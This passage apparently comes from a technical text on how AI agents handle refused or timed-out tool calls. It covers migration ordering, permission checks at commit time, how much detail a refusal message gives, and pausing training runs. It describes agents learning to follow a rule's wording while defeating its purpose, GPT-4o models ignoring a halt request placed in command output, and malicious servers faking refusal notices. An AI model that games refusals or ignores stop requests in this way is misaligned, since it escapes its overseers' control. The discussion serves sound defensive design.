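The new database refused the write explicitly, but sometimes a call times out, and the agent doesn't know whether the action was completed fully, partly or not at all. Retrying may duplicate the action, while giving up may leave it undone. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a tool error led an agent to create a duplicate event in a calendar-like application. The agent then added a session to the wrong event. Each later call succeeded, so the log looked fine, and only comparing the database before and after the run revealed the mistake. An agent should therefore read the current state before it retries or compensates.

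### When to check permissions

The simplest way to improve the migration is for the agent to write each batch to the new database, check it and only then delete the old copy. A refusal at any point then leaves every record in at least one database. However, some records exist twice for a while, and staff might change one copy and not the other.

The agent could also check its permissions before it starts and request any it lacks while nothing has changed yet. This avoids many half-finished tasks, and the benefit grows with the length of the task. The migration has 24 deletions and writes in total. If each had an independent 1% chance of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 21%. In about half of those cases, the first refused step would be a write whose deletion had already gone through.

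An early check can become outdated, though. The permission in the example was valid when the agent started, and an administrator can also withdraw a permission partway through a task. If the system relies only on the early check, the agent continues with a permission it no longer has, but a system that checks again at every call may refuse one when stopping would do the most harm.

One way to resolve this is to delay the irreversible part and check permission again at the moment of commitment:

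1. The agent prepares the new records as a draft that no other program uses.
2. It verifies the draft and leaves the old records alone.
3. The system checks all the permissions again and, if they are still valid, makes the new records live and removes the old ones.

If the third step is refused, the agent loses only the work of preparing the draft. When a task involves two separate databases, each must first guarantee that it can carry out its part, and then both commit. The records stay locked in between, so a crash at that point can block other users until somebody fixes the problem. Some actions, such as sending an email, can be prepared in advance but not undone, so they belong at the end, after everything else has succeeded.

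### What to tell a refused agent

Developers disagree about how much to tell an agent when its tool call is refused. The case for giving a reason is mostly practical. An agent that sees only "Refused" can't tell whether to correct a typing error, wait ten minutes or ask for permission. If it learns that it may read only July, it can look for a date in July instead of trying August. Without a reason, it may repeat the call or try others at random, which wastes time and fills the security log with false alarms.

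The argument against giving an agent a detailed reason for a refusal is that the reason also describes the rule. A message that names a protected file confirms that the file exists. A message that gives an exact limit shows the agent where the rule stops applying, and some rules only approximate what their designers wanted to prevent. An agent under pressure to finish its task may then follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose. Training can make this worse because it reinforces whatever led to a completed task, and the reward doesn't usually depend on whether the agent respected the purpose of a refusal.

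But secrecy is a weak defence, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts in training can learn a lot about a rule just from which calls are refused. If a rule is safe only while its details are secret, it is better to improve the rule.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent the type of refusal, whether retrying could help, and whom to ask, while sending the details to a person. Sharma and Grossman's system shows the user which permission is missing. It also tells the agent which access was denied. That disclosure seems harmless for a calendar but might not be for a fraud check.

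Where the message appears also matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ignored a halt request in a command's output but acknowledged the same request in the conversation. A harness can therefore send the agent a refusal as a separate message, apart from the data. It should do this only for refusals from trusted systems, because a malicious server could write a fake notice to manipulate the agent. Munirathinam's notices always included a reason, so those experiments can't show whether the reason made agents more likely to comply.

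### Pausing a whole training run

If an agent acts without authorisation during training, stopping that one agent may not be enough. Many copies usually run at the same time using the same network, so others may do the same thing, and the developer may have to pause the whole training run.

Pausing training is a safe no-op for the model itself, because the developer saves the network's parameters and they stay the same until training resumes. But if an agent has changed something on a real system, the change remains when the run stops, and somebody has to find it and repair it.
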